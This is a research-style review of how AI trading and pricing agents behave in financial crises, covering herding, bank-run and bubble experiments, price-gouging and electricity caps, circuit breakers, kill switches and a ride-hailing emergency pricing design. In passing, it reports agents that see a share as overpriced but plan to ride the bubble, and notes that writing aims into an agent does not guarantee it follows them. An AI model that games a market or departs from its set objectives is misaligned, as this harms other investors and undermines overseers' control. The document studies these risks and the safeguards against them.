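|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hints, first version | 61% | 46% |
| Followed their own hints, second version | 97% | 51% |
| Would make the same trade whatever the hint said | 0–9% | About 20% |

The models did not herd in either version, but they sometimes traded against the crowd because they ignored the history of trades. For example, suppose the price starts at 50 and rises to about 84 after two purchases, since both buyers probably had good hints. A third trader with a good hint should value the asset at about 93 and buy. A model that uses only its own hint values the asset at 70, which is below the price, so it sells.

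The models also earned less by ignoring the crowd. In the second version, herding would have been the best choice in more than a third of decisions, but the models never did it. Hansen and Lee then told them when following others was profitable. The models herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit may therefore cause some of the herding that the original models avoided.

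These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because the two experiments distribute information differently. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate hint, so traders who relied on their own information often acted differently. In the false-commentary test, everyone received the same message. Agents that ignore each other's trades can still act alike if they all use the same news service.

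Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the hints. The models' average results hardly changed when green meant good news and red meant bad news. With the colours reversed, a quarter of all decisions contradicted the hint, although the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. A crisis can similarly reverse the meaning of a familiar signal. In March 2020, many frightened investors sold the Treasuries they would normally have bought.

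### Runs on funds and banks

In a run, each investor has to guess what the others will do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, used a simple model of an investment fund to study this. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to withdraw. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. Anyone who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing and W is the number of investors who withdraw. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets in a hurry, which the remaining investors bear.

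At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if nobody withdraws, 1.00 if 20 others do and about 0.79 if all 29 others do. Each investor therefore does best by doing what most others do. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes when θ lies between 0.5 and about 0.77.

Anand and colleagues gave identical instructions to separate copies of DeepSeek R1. When the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, all the copies made the same correct choice, but in the middle range they split. Their written reasoning almost always gave the correct break-even number of withdrawals, but it contained different assumptions about the other investors. Some copies expected everyone to choose the outcome best for the group, so they stayed in the fund. Others withdrew because they either expected everyone to play safe or were preparing for the worst.

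In another test, giving each copy a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ instead of the exact value made the copies more consistent. They formed similar expectations of one another, and nearly all withdrew below about the same threshold. Unlike in the false-commentary test, the errors were small and independent, and the copies knew that the estimates were inexact.

The researchers also tested Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. These programs coordinated well but withdrew too often when the fund could default. Suppose a program has correctly learned that staying pays 1.6 on average, while withdrawing always pays 1. After each result, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it received. Five defaults in a row, each paying nothing, would cut the estimate for staying from 1.6 to about 0.94. The program then usually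 withdraws, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct the estimate. Dou and colleagues, whom Anand and colleagues cite, found that programs of this type can learn to coordinate their trades for higher profits, but in the fund, coordination led to unnecessary withdrawals.

The ECB game has a single round, so a split among the investors cannot affect later decisions. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) uses a 12-round game in which each round of withdrawals affects the next. Fifteen agents have deposits in a bank. If withdrawals exceed the bank's cash, it sells assets at a discount, and the remaining depositors see its weaker accounts one round later. The bank can survive if enough of them stay.

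Fu and colleagues tested seven models, five times each. They also ran two similar experiments, one where lenders decide whether to renew a company's loans and one where backers decide whether to fund a project. They then tried three kinds of agreement that let agents commit their money for a time.

| Share of runs that succeeded | No agreement | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreement proposed by the bank, borrower or founder | Coalition formed by the agents |
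|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Borrower repays its debts | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Project gets its funding | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Without an agreement, the bank failed every time with four of the seven models and survived every time with DeepSeek. The project did better because waiting did no damage and backers who waited could still join later. In the bank and loan experiments, promised payments helped less than free agreements. The bank or borrower offered these payments sparingly because they added to what it owed.

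Early commitments seem to matter most. Among the runs with agreements, 82 per cent succeeded when agents had committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37 per cent when they had committed 10 per cent or less. Some of this difference may come from the models, because a model that tends to cooperate is likely both to commit early and to stay.

The high failure rates are not forecasts for real banks, since Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which failure was likely without coordination. The way they turned answers into actions may also have produced extra withdrawals. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to draw the action at random. An agent that gives a probability of only 5 per cent in each of 12 rounds has a 46 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point, although it might stay every time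 if it had to choose directly.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how agents would run shops, because deciding whether to keep money in a bank doesn't involve setting a price for the last 100 cans of heating fuel or limiting how many each customer can buy.

### Why bubble experiments disagree

A price bubble matters in a crisis because the price may later fall fast enough to force borrowers to sell. Economists have long studied bubbles in laboratory markets where everyone can calculate what a share is worth, and *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used one of these designs. A share pays an average dividend of 0.70 per period, and the experimenters buy it back for 14 at the end. Since 14 in cash also earns 0.70 in interest per period, the share is worth 14 throughout. A buyer who pays 20 will lose money unless someone else later pays more.

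Henning and colleagues found that some models traded close to this value, while human markets produced large bubbles. Ouyang and Sui (2026) used nearly the same design with 14 models in *Dissecting AI Trading* and found much larger errors for two of the same models. The table converts their results into the typical distance between the market price and the value of 14.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
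|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.03 |
| People | 20.7 | – |

The reason for the gap is unclear. The first experiment ran for 30 periods and the second for 20, and some instructions may have differed. Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, so chance may also have played a part. Behaviour can change a lot between versions of one product, as it did with the two Llama models, so a favourable result for an older model is weak evidence about its successor.

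Ouyang and Sui found that prompts encouraging agents to chase trends made bubbles larger, while prompts directing them to the share's true value made bubbles smaller. During bubbles, agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the share was overpriced and described a plan to sell it later. The corrective prompts relied on a known, constant true value, which real traders lack.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where expectations affect the price directly. Six agents forecast the next price, and the current price is

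(average forecast + 3)/1.05

The price equals the asset's true value of 60 if every agent forecasts 60, but it rises to about 98 if every agent forecasts 100, so a forecast far above the true value can still be close to the resulting price. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In the original experiment, which used human participants, bubbles formed in five of the six markets.

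When all six agents used the same model, five of the 15 models formed bubbles. Three, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles require agents capable enough to project a trend but not capable enough to work out the true value. One model, Qwen3-14B, stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

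Mixed markets were much harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of the models had formed bubbles on their own. About half of the 50 runs with this same line-up produced a bubble. Some bubbles appeared only after 25 calm periods, so a short test could easily have missed them.

The more capable models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, changed their strategy when each traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Each first forecast a price of 60 and earned little, because the Qwen copies were pushing the price up, and then began to follow the trend. Gemini tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned more than they did, but it made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious, which reduced both the swings and its earnings. A model's behaviour among copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a market with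 other traders.

### Which remedies reduced forced selling?

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tests whether using different models could reduce the danger that similar ones may pose, in a simulated stock market where AI systems manage many clients' savings. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules instead of running language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on Ross and colleagues' estimates.

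Kohli's agents also follow automatic risk rules. Suppose a client holds 60 per cent of their savings in shares, and the agent must keep the portfolio's yearly volatility at or below 12 per cent. If measured volatility rises to 18 per cent, the agent cuts the shares to 40 per cent. A second rule sells half of a client's risky investments after a loss of more than 15 per cent. Each rule protects the individual client, but when many agents measure the same volatility and sell on the same day, they push prices down and may trigger further sales.

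Kohli measured how far the agents made the market fall over five-day periods. When agents managed 5 per cent of the market, they caused a fall of more than about 1.4 per cent in only 1 per cent of those periods. This threshold was roughly one and a half to two times as large as the one for automated advisers that had the same opinions but checked each client's portfolio only once a month. The table shows how the threshold changed with each remedy.

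| Change | Effect on the severe five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers instead of one dominant supplier | No measurable effect |
| More personalised opinions | 6% larger |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions, at the highest level tested | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on the agents' share of daily trading when their orders surge | 35% smaller |
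| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

Changing suppliers did not help because the agents' opinions mostly led them to swap one share for another. The market as a whole fell when the risk rules made many agents sell shares for cash. Random noise made the agents replace their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once, which cost clients money without preventing the sales for cash.

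The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility limit, giving agents different settings reduced the severe fall by 65 per cent, while slowing trading reduced it by 19 per cent. When every agent sold after a large loss, slowing trading reduced the fall by 34 per cent, and giving agents different settings had no clear effect.

Having several suppliers helped when only one of them spread false information. An error at a supplier with 80 per cent of the agents made the market fall by about 1 per cent, compared with about 0.2 per cent when the same error occurred at one of ten equal suppliers. When all the suppliers received the same false information, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent, whether there were ten equal suppliers or one dominant one. This agrees with the false-commentary experiment, where the shared message caused the damage.

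Kohli also replayed actual share prices with such agents managing 10 per cent of the market. In the 2020 crash, the agents deepened the overall fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the three remedies, they deepened it by 2.5 points, although this figure is very uncertain. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the final low slightly less deep because they had sold early and started to buy back before prices reached the bottom.

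The simulation represents other investors only through a formula for how trades move prices. Real investors might buy when the agents sell, or sell first if they expect the agents to sell. Slower selling also leaves a client exposed for longer if prices keep falling. Kohli found that the three remedies had no measurable cost to clients on average, but the estimated effect ranged from a loss of about 1 per cent a year to a gain of 2.7 per cent under different market assumptions.

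## How can crisis behaviour be specified in advance?

Governments, exchanges and electricity regulators have written emergency rules for decades. A complete rule specifies what starts it (the trigger), what people or programs may do while it applies, and what ends it (the exit). Lawmakers wrote many of the older rules for courts to interpret months later, but an automated agent has to apply a rule within seconds. A word like "excessive" therefore has to be defined as a numerical limit, measured from a baseline price on a set date.

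### California's 10 per cent cap

According to *Price Gouging During a Pandemic*, 34 American states, Washington, D.C. and some territories had laws against price gouging when the pandemic began, but there was no federal statute. California's law is one of the easier ones to turn into a program.

In the text that FindLaw lists as current in January 2026, the price cap begins when the president, the governor or a local authority declares an emergency. For the next 30 days, sellers may not charge more than 10 per cent above what they charged immediately before the declaration. The cap covers food, fuel, medical supplies and other listed essentials. Officials can extend it, though local ones only by 30 days at a time. Violators can face a year in jail and a $10,000 fine.

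Suppose a shop buys battery packs for $12 and sells them for $20, a markup of $8.

| Situation | Highest price | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's costs stay the same | $22.00 | 1.1 × $20 |
| The pack was on sale for $15 before the declaration | $22.00 | 1.1 × the normal price of $20 |
| The supplier raises its price to $17 | $27.50 | 1.1 × ($17 + $8) |
| A new seller enters and pays $17 a pack | $25.50 | 1.5 × $17 |

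The $27.50 is less certain than the other figures. The shop must also prove that the higher price is directly attributable to higher costs, and its costs rose by only $5, so a cautious agent would stop at $25. It is unclear whether the shop's customary markup is $8 or two-thirds of the cost, and if it is two-thirds, the ceiling would be about $31. A programmer has to choose one reading, preferably after asking a lawyer.

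The baseline is just as easy to get wrong. For all 30 days, the 10 per cent limit applies to the price before the declaration. If a programmer limited each day's price to 10 per cent above the previous day's, the $20 pack could cost $349 after 30 days. People also buy batteries before a storm arrives, so an agent may already have raised the price to $35 when the governor declares the emergency. It could then charge $38.50. Officials can prevent this by choosing an earlier baseline date in the declaration, but the agent then needs a record of its past prices.

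On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed an amendment that will probably take effect in January 2027. *SB 1365* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps the cap and makes the cost exceptions affirmative defences, which a seller has to raise and prove. Read literally, the new wording applies the ceiling of 110 per cent of cost plus markup only to sellers who rely on higher labour or material costs for a service. A shop whose supplier charged more would then have to show only that this caused its increase, though courts may read the wording differently. Under either version, an agent should store the supplier's invoice with every price it raises above the basic cap.

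### New York puts numbers on "excessive"

New York's law has long prohibited "unconscionably excessive" prices for essentials during an "abnormal disruption of the market". The statute, in FindLaw's text, lists causes such as bad weather, power failures and civil disorder, and leaves a court to decide whether a price was too high. Its definition of a disruption ends by referring to a state of emergency declared by the governor, but R Street Institute's *New York’s Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* (2025) maintains that the state can enforce the law without such a declaration. An agent can check a list of declarations, but it cannot reliably predict whether a court will later find that a market was abnormally disrupted.

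In January 2026 New York's attorney general finalised rules that add numerical thresholds for price gouging. *Understanding New York's New Price-Gouging Rules* (Ryan, 2026) explains that a price increase of more than 10 per cent during a disruption now counts as presumptive evidence of gouging, as does any increase by a seller with more than 30 per cent of the market. Sellers can rebut the presumption by showing that their profit per sale stayed the same or that costs outside their control rose.

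For an agent that changes prices all day, "the price before the emergency" could mean any of hundreds of numbers. A draft of the rules, described by the National Law Review, used the median price for the same item at the same time one week earlier. Newsday gives the example of a ride-hailing company charging 15 per cent more in a blizzard than the median for the same ride a week before. Suppose five riders paid $12, $12, $14, $18 and $30 for the same trip at about 10 p.m. last Friday. The median is $14, so a fare above $15.40 this Friday, 10 per cent above the median, would raise the presumption. Using the median keeps the unusually high $30 fare from distorting the baseline. But a single week is a short record, and a concert last Friday could have doubled most of the fares. R Street objects that such a baseline penalises sellers for responding to changed conditions.

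R Street also describes an enforcement case about how a seller divided its costs. During an ice storm in January 1998, a hardware store in the small town of Chazy had one generator in stock, so it sent a truck to Vermont for 54 more. The store sold 40 generators at its ordinary markup and put the whole cost of the trip on the other 14. The state fined it, arguing that it should have spread the cost over all the weekend's sales. If the trip had cost $1,400, the store's method would have recovered that by adding $100 to each of 14 generators, and the state's by adding about $26 to each of 54. R Street wants states to repeal these laws and chose a case that suits its argument, but a rule that lets sellers pass on costs needs to specify how to divide them.

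### A cap based on Uber's own fares

In July 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general on a fare cap that its software could calculate. Virtanen's *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* reports that during an abnormal market disruption, fares would stay within the range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices. Those three prices had to come from different days, according to Mondaq's *State AGs In The News* (2014).

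Requiring the excluded prices to come from different days can lower the cap. Suppose each day counts once, by its highest multiplier, and the top five days reached 4.5, 3.9, 3.2, 2.8 and 2.7. The cap is then 2.8. Without the requirement, Uber could have excluded three prices from New Year's Eve and used a fourth from the same night, perhaps 4.2, as its cap. The daily figures are invented, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard* reports that 2.8 was the real cap in New York during a blizzard in January 2015.

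With this formula, nobody has to work out a fair price during an emergency. But the formula is permissive. It lets a $10 trip cost $28, and four expensive days within two months are enough to raise the cap. A cap of 2.8 would have allowed the 2.1 multiplier that a rider reported after the London Bridge attack. Uber extended the policy to the rest of the United States but evidently not to Sydney, where fares quadrupled five months later.

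According to Vaughan's *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*, the New York agreement ran for three years. It is uncertain how far the state statutes cover passenger rides. California's definition of transport services refers to moving property. A New York bill, summarised by BillTrack50 (2025), would explicitly add for-hire transport to the price-gouging law. It was in committee in January 2026.

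### Electricity caps that start by themselves

After the 2021 winter storm, Texas lawmakers ordered an emergency price rule that could take effect without a meeting of regulators. *Tex. Utils. Code Section 39.160*, as published by Public.Law, sets the trigger for the rule and leaves the conditions for ending it to the Public Utility Commission. The commission approved its version on 30 November 2023, by which time the normal cap on wholesale offers was $5,000 per megawatt-hour, according to the American Public Power Association.

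| Part | The Texas rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The system-wide price has been at the $5,000 cap for 12 hours, not necessarily in a row, within any 24 |
| Permitted behaviour | Generators may offer power at up to $2,000; the market price can be lower |
| Exit without a grid emergency | 24 hours after the start |
| Exit after a grid emergency | At least 24 hours after the start, and only once 24 hours have passed since the emergency ended; a new emergency in that time restarts the count |
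| Costs above the cap | ERCOT, the grid operator, reimburses the extra cost of producing the power if the generator can verify it |

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting Amendments to 16 TAC §25.509* shows how small changes in wording can affect whether a crisis rule starts. The draft trigger used the "average" system-wide price, but ERCOT pointed out that congestion on power lines could keep that average just below the cap throughout an emergency, so the rule would never start. The commission deleted "average" and cut the minimum duration from 72 hours to 24. Some companies had wanted no minimum, while large industrial users had asked for 120 hours because damaged power stations may need more than three days to return to service.

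Suppose a home buys electricity at the wholesale price and uses 50 kilowatt-hours evenly over each cold day. It would owe $175 for a first day with 12 hours at $5,000 per megawatt-hour and 12 at the emergency cap of $2,000, then $100 for each further day at the emergency cap. At the 2021 cap, it would have owed $450 a day. The rule therefore limits the cost of a long emergency much more than that of a short one.

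A cap also has to leave generators willing to produce. Australia had an automatic cap in June 2022, when coal plants were out of service and fuel was expensive. *June 2022 administered pricing event*, by the market's rule-maker, AEMC, reports that prices could normally reach A$15,100 per megawatt-hour, but were capped at A$300 once the sum of a region's prices over seven days passed A$1,359,100. The market sets a price every five minutes, so about 90 prices at the maximum, or seven and a half hours, were enough to reach the threshold.

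On 10 June several regions were close to the threshold, and generators offered much less power, according to *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022*, a report by the market operator, AEMO. AEMO had to order some of them to run. Queensland crossed the threshold on 12 June, other regions followed, and more generators withdrew. At A$40 per gigajoule of gas, a power station that burns ten gigajoules per megawatt-hour spends A$400 on fuel, so it loses A$100 on every megawatt-hour it sells at the A$300 cap. On 15 June AEMO suspended the whole market, which covers most of eastern and southern Australia. For more than a week it set prices by a schedule and directed power stations itself.

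Generators could claim compensation for costs above the cap, but they had to apply afterwards. Those that AEMO ordered to run also received compensation, so waiting for an order may have seemed safer than volunteering. The first cuts came before the cap applied, and some generators were short of fuel, so the cap was probably not the only cause. Australia later doubled the cap to A$600.

Texas also relies on reimbursement. ERCOT warned that limiting reimbursement would discourage generators from running, and the commission set no limit. But the commission declined to reimburse all operating costs. A generator that claims more than $5,000 per megawatt-hour must also provide extra evidence, such as fuel contracts if ERCOT asks for them.

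### Limits and pauses in trading

Trading rules tend to be more precise than price-gouging laws because exchanges enforce them with software. These rules apply at different levels, from a single order to a whole market.

| Control | Trigger | What may continue | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order is too large or its price is too far from the market's | All other orders | The trader corrects the order, or an authorised person approves it |
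| Price band for US shares | A trade would take place too far from the average price of the past five minutes; the band is 5 per cent either way for most large companies | Trades inside the band | The band moves with the average, but if quotes stay stuck at its edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes |
| US market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | No share trading | After 15 minutes at the first two levels, or the next trading day at the third |
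| Kill switch | A person or a monitoring program activates it | Nothing from that agent, and the switch cancels its open orders | A person restarts the agent |

The European Union has required algorithmic trading firms to have pre-trade limits and a kill switch since 2018. In the United States, a 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. How well such rules work depends on each firm's settings. Citigroup's limit on a single order, for example, was too high at $2 billion.

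A kill switch also leaves the agent's existing positions open. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of bonds and is about to sell futures as a hedge when somebody stops it. The firm now bears the full risk of a fall in bond prices. A more useful setting might let the agent send only orders that reduce its risk. But if hundreds of agents that own the same falling asset switch to that setting, they will all sell it.

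### Pauses with side effects

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5 per cent, trading paused for 15 minutes, and if it fell 7 per cent, the market closed for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it hit both within half an hour of the opening, and that evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker.

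When trading resumed after the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. Anyone who needed cash that day had a reason to sell immediately, and those sales brought the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the American system, the first and second thresholds are six points apart. The S&P 500 hit the first threshold on four days in March 2020 and never reached the second.

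That comparison supports wider gaps, but it does not prove that the circuit breaker caused China's falls. The currency was also weakening, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week. The Chinese and Australian rules had a similar design problem, because both brought a drastic change at a threshold that everyone could see approaching. If the restrictions were more gradual, traders would gain less by acting just before they took effect.

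On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US price bands for individual securities triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, most of them funds, according to SEC staff. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. Market makers price such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares opened late or paused, so market makers could not value the funds confidently or hedge what they bought. They quoted cautiously or withdrew, the funds fell far below the value of their holdings, and more pauses followed.

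Some pauses also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's shares fall to $70 when they are worth $100. If the price can rise only 5 per cent before each five-minute pause, and trading reopens at the price where it stopped, the shares will have triggered seven pauses by the time they reach $98.50. The price would stay below $100 for at least 35 minutes even if every trader knew what the shares were worth. Exchanges later changed their reopening auctions to let prices move further after a pause.

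### What a market maker still owes

If a rule lets market makers stop trading in every crisis, they can leave when other traders most need them. But forcing them to continue regardless could bankrupt them, and few firms would agree to that beforehand. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/578 is meant to separate the situations in which market makers may stop from those in which they must continue.

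| Conditions | How they arise | The market maker's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No special condition applies | Quote firm, competitive prices to buy and sell, in similar sizes, for at least half of the day's trading hours |
| Stressed | Prices and volumes change sharply by the exchange's own measures, or trading resumes after a volatility pause | The same duty, but exchanges must take the extra risk into account in the incentives they offer |
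| Exceptional | Volatility pauses affect most instruments in a market segment, or there is war, civil unrest, cyber sabotage or disorderly trading; also if the firm itself cannot manage its risk prudently, for example because a data feed fails | The firm may stop quoting |

The exchange announces when most exceptional conditions begin and when normal trading resumes, so firms do not each decide on their own. A firm with its own technical fault can stop without waiting for an announcement.

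A market maker can easily meet this duty without quoting at all during a flash crash. On an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours, it has to quote for four and a quarter, and a 20-minute crash takes up only 4 per cent of the day. Regulators could require quotes in every half-hour, but firms would then charge more for the risk, perhaps through wider spreads on ordinary days.

A fallback mode can also reduce a market maker's activity in steps. Suppose five firms each bid for 1,000 shares near the current price. If all five stop, those bids disappear. If each instead cuts its bid to 200 shares and doubles its spread, the firms still bid for 1,000 shares in total, and none takes on more than a fifth of its usual quantity. A full stop is still right for a firm that can't trust its own prices, since its quotes would lose money and mislead other traders.

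### Two proposals for AI trading agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, suggested in June 2026 that researchers use simulated markets to explore further safeguards. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asks whether markets need controls that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, and whether agents' objectives could include public-policy aims. She presented both as questions to investigate.

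The case for a market-wide stop is that no single firm can see or halt a fault that many firms share. If 50 firms use the same model and it misreads a headline, someone at each firm has to notice the error before using that firm's kill switch, whereas a market-wide stop could halt all 50 agents in the same second.

Whoever operates that control would have to decide quickly whether the models are faulty or prices are falling for a good reason. A stop for all traders would also block people who need to sell, while a stop for AI agents alone could remove buyers. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that AI trading agents could threaten liquidity provision. The more markets rely on such agents for liquidity, the more harm a sudden stop would do. Trading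 might also move to another country's exchange. A switch that can halt a national market is also an obvious target for hackers, which is a serious drawback given that Breeden's most immediate concern in the speech was cyberattacks.

Public-policy aims would work earlier, while the agent is deciding what to trade. In a simple version, the agent maximises

its owner's profit − k × the harm its trades do to others

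where k is a weight that a regulator chooses. Suppose an immediate sale would save the owner £50,000, but would push prices down and cost other investors £200,000. The agent sells now if k is below 0.25 and otherwise waits or sells more slowly.

Nobody can measure the harm so precisely. When 1,000 agents each sell a little, each one's effect may be negligible even though the combined fall is severe. Waiting also costs the agent's owner money, which may conflict with the firm's duty to its client, and firms with a lower k would attract customers. If regulators forced every firm to use the same formula, the agents might all hold back and then all sell at the same moment. Other traders could also exploit an agent they knew would buy when prices fell. Writing an aim into an agent does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. According to the Bank of England record of November 2026, recent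 incidents had illustrated the difficulty of aligning and controlling both single agents and groups of them.

As a last resort, a market-wide stop has the stronger case because it does not require agents to understand the public interest. Its trigger would need to require evidence of a shared fault, such as many firms reporting the same bad output, not just falling prices.

### A fallback mode for a ride-hailing agent

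Suppose a company's pricing agent sets a fare multiplier for each area of a British city every five minutes. After a sudden attack, an official declaration of emergency would come too late to be the only trigger for the agent's crisis rules. In 2020 dozens of US state attorneys general asked online marketplaces for protections that would start as soon as their systems detected a price spike, according to Cooley's *COVID-19* (2020). Unusual demand is a better signal for an agent that sets the price itself, because it can appear before the fare has risen far.

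The mode below has two stages. An alert limits the multiplier while a person checks what is happening, and an emergency removes surge pricing. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | What the agent does | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for an alert | Starts when requests in an area exceed four times the median for that weekday and time over the past eight weeks, with no event on the city's calendar | Whether the demand comes from an emergency or something harmless |
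| Trigger for an emergency | Starts when an approved police, ambulance or city account reports a serious incident, or when a duty manager decides; covers everywhere within 3 km | Whether the report is genuine, and whether 3 km is far enough |
| Cap | In an alert, limits the multiplier to 1.1 times its eight-week median for that time; in an emergency, charges the normal fare. In both, pays drivers as if the surge had continued, up to twice the normal fare, from a £50,000 fund | Who gets a car first, where drivers can safely go, and whether to add money |
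| Exit | Ends an alert when a manager closes it, or after two hours. Lets a manager end an emergency once requests have stayed below twice the normal level for 30 minutes. Ends it after 12 hours unless a second manager renews it. Then raises the multiplier by at most 0.2 per update | Whether the danger has passed |
| Escalation | Calls the duty manager at once, a deputy after five minutes without an answer and the head of operations after ten. Keeps the cap on while it waits. Lets one manager tighten the cap but requires two to loosen it | Whether to override the mode |
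| Record | Stores the requests, available cars, unmet requests, multipliers with and without the cap, and each manager's decision and reasons. Refunds any surge charges paid since the incident began | When the incident began and which trips it affected |

Several of these choices respond to failures elsewhere. The 12-hour limit is there because a temporary setting at Citigroup stayed in place for two years. Drivers receive a separate payment because a cap on fares could otherwise discourage them from working. Reimbursement for generators serves the same purpose. Only approved accounts can start an emergency automatically, because some language models sold everything after one fake headline.

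Suppose an attack begins at 10:07 on a Saturday night, in an area that normally has 40 requests every five minutes and a median multiplier of 1.2. The police post a notice at 10:28, as they did after the London Bridge attack. The other figures are invented.

| Time | Requests in the past five minutes | What happens | Multiplier without the mode | Multiplier with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 45 | An ordinary Saturday night | 1.2 | 1.2 |
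| 10:10 | 130 | Demand jumps but stays below the alert level of 160 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10:15 | 210 | The alert starts, and the agent calls the duty manager | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10:20 | 260 | The duty manager has not answered, so the agent calls the deputy | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 10:30 | 240 | The police notice starts the emergency | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 12:40 | 70 | Requests have stayed below 80 for 30 minutes, but the deputy keeps the emergency open because streets are still closed | 1.3 | 1.0 |
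| 2:00 | 45 | The police reopen the streets, and the deputy ends the emergency | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Uber switched surge pricing off around London Bridge at 10:50. With the same police notice, this mode would have restored normal fares 20 minutes earlier, even if the demand alert had failed. A rider who took a £10 trip at 10:12 would pay £16 and later get £6 back. The missed update at 10:10 matters because, as in London, the refund would not help anyone who walked instead. An alert level of three times normal demand would have caught it, but would also trigger more often when trains are cancelled or it suddenly rains. Each false alert would cost the company money and might lengthen waits, because the lower fare puts off fewer riders.

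At twice the normal fare, a driver on a £10 trip receives an extra £10, ignoring the company's commission, so the fund would cover 5,000 such trips. But extra pay can't produce enough cars immediately. If 240 people request a ride and 60 cars are free, 180 people have to wait unless the fare is high enough to put some of them off. A car making ten-minute trips to the nearest open station could make about four times as many trips as one taking people 40 minutes home, if the return times are in the same proportion. But some riders would be stranded at the station, and others may be injured or unable to walk.

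The extra pay could also draw drivers towards the attackers. Once the police publish a cordon, the agent can move pick-up points outside it. Until then, the deputy has to either choose pick-up points based on incomplete reports or stop pick-ups in the area and leave people there without a ride.

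## How can crisis behaviour be tested in advance?

The first draft of Texas's emergency price rule had a trigger that might never have activated it. ERCOT found the fault by comparing the wording with how prices form. Close reading catches only some faults, and to find the rest, a company has to test the agent in crisis-like conditions. The simplest tests need one agent and some old data, while the most ambitious involve dozens of firms and take more than a year.

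### Replaying a past crisis

In a replay, a tester feeds an agent recorded prices and orders from a past crisis and logs the agent's responses. The events are real, and mechanical faults are easy to see. For example, a replay of 24 August 2015 would show whether a trading agent tries to sell funds whose trading has paused.

Replay is a poor guide to what an agent would have earned or lost, because the recorded market barely reacts to the agent's trades. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, identify this as the method's key weakness. An agent might sell 1,000 shares a minute for ten minutes in a recorded market where the price stays at $50. Each sale uses up the best bids and brings in $49.95 a share on average. The replay then moves to the next recorded minute, where the bids are back as if nobody had sold, so the agent collects $499,500 in total.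 In a live market, other traders would notice the selling and lower their bids. If each sale left the price 20 cents lower, the last one would start at $48.20, and the agent would collect $490,500.

The replay also leaves a safeguard untested. An agent that must stop once the price has fallen 3 per cent would stop after the eighth sale in the live market. In the replay the price never falls, so the stop is never triggered. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) warns that a simulator that omits the effect of the user's own trades "overstates profits and understates risk".

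The error is larger when the agent's trades affect its own speed, as they did in 2010. In the earlier example with six resales per contract, the algorithm speeds up to about 2,400 contracts a minute. A replay would leave out the resales, so the algorithm would sell fewer than 1,000 a minute.

*Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) notes that researchers often assume small orders have a negligible lasting effect on the price. Its own tests use a replay in which other traders do not respond to the agent. The assumption is reasonable on a normal day, but not when the order book has shrunk to 1 per cent of its usual depth, because an ordinary order is then large relative to the book.

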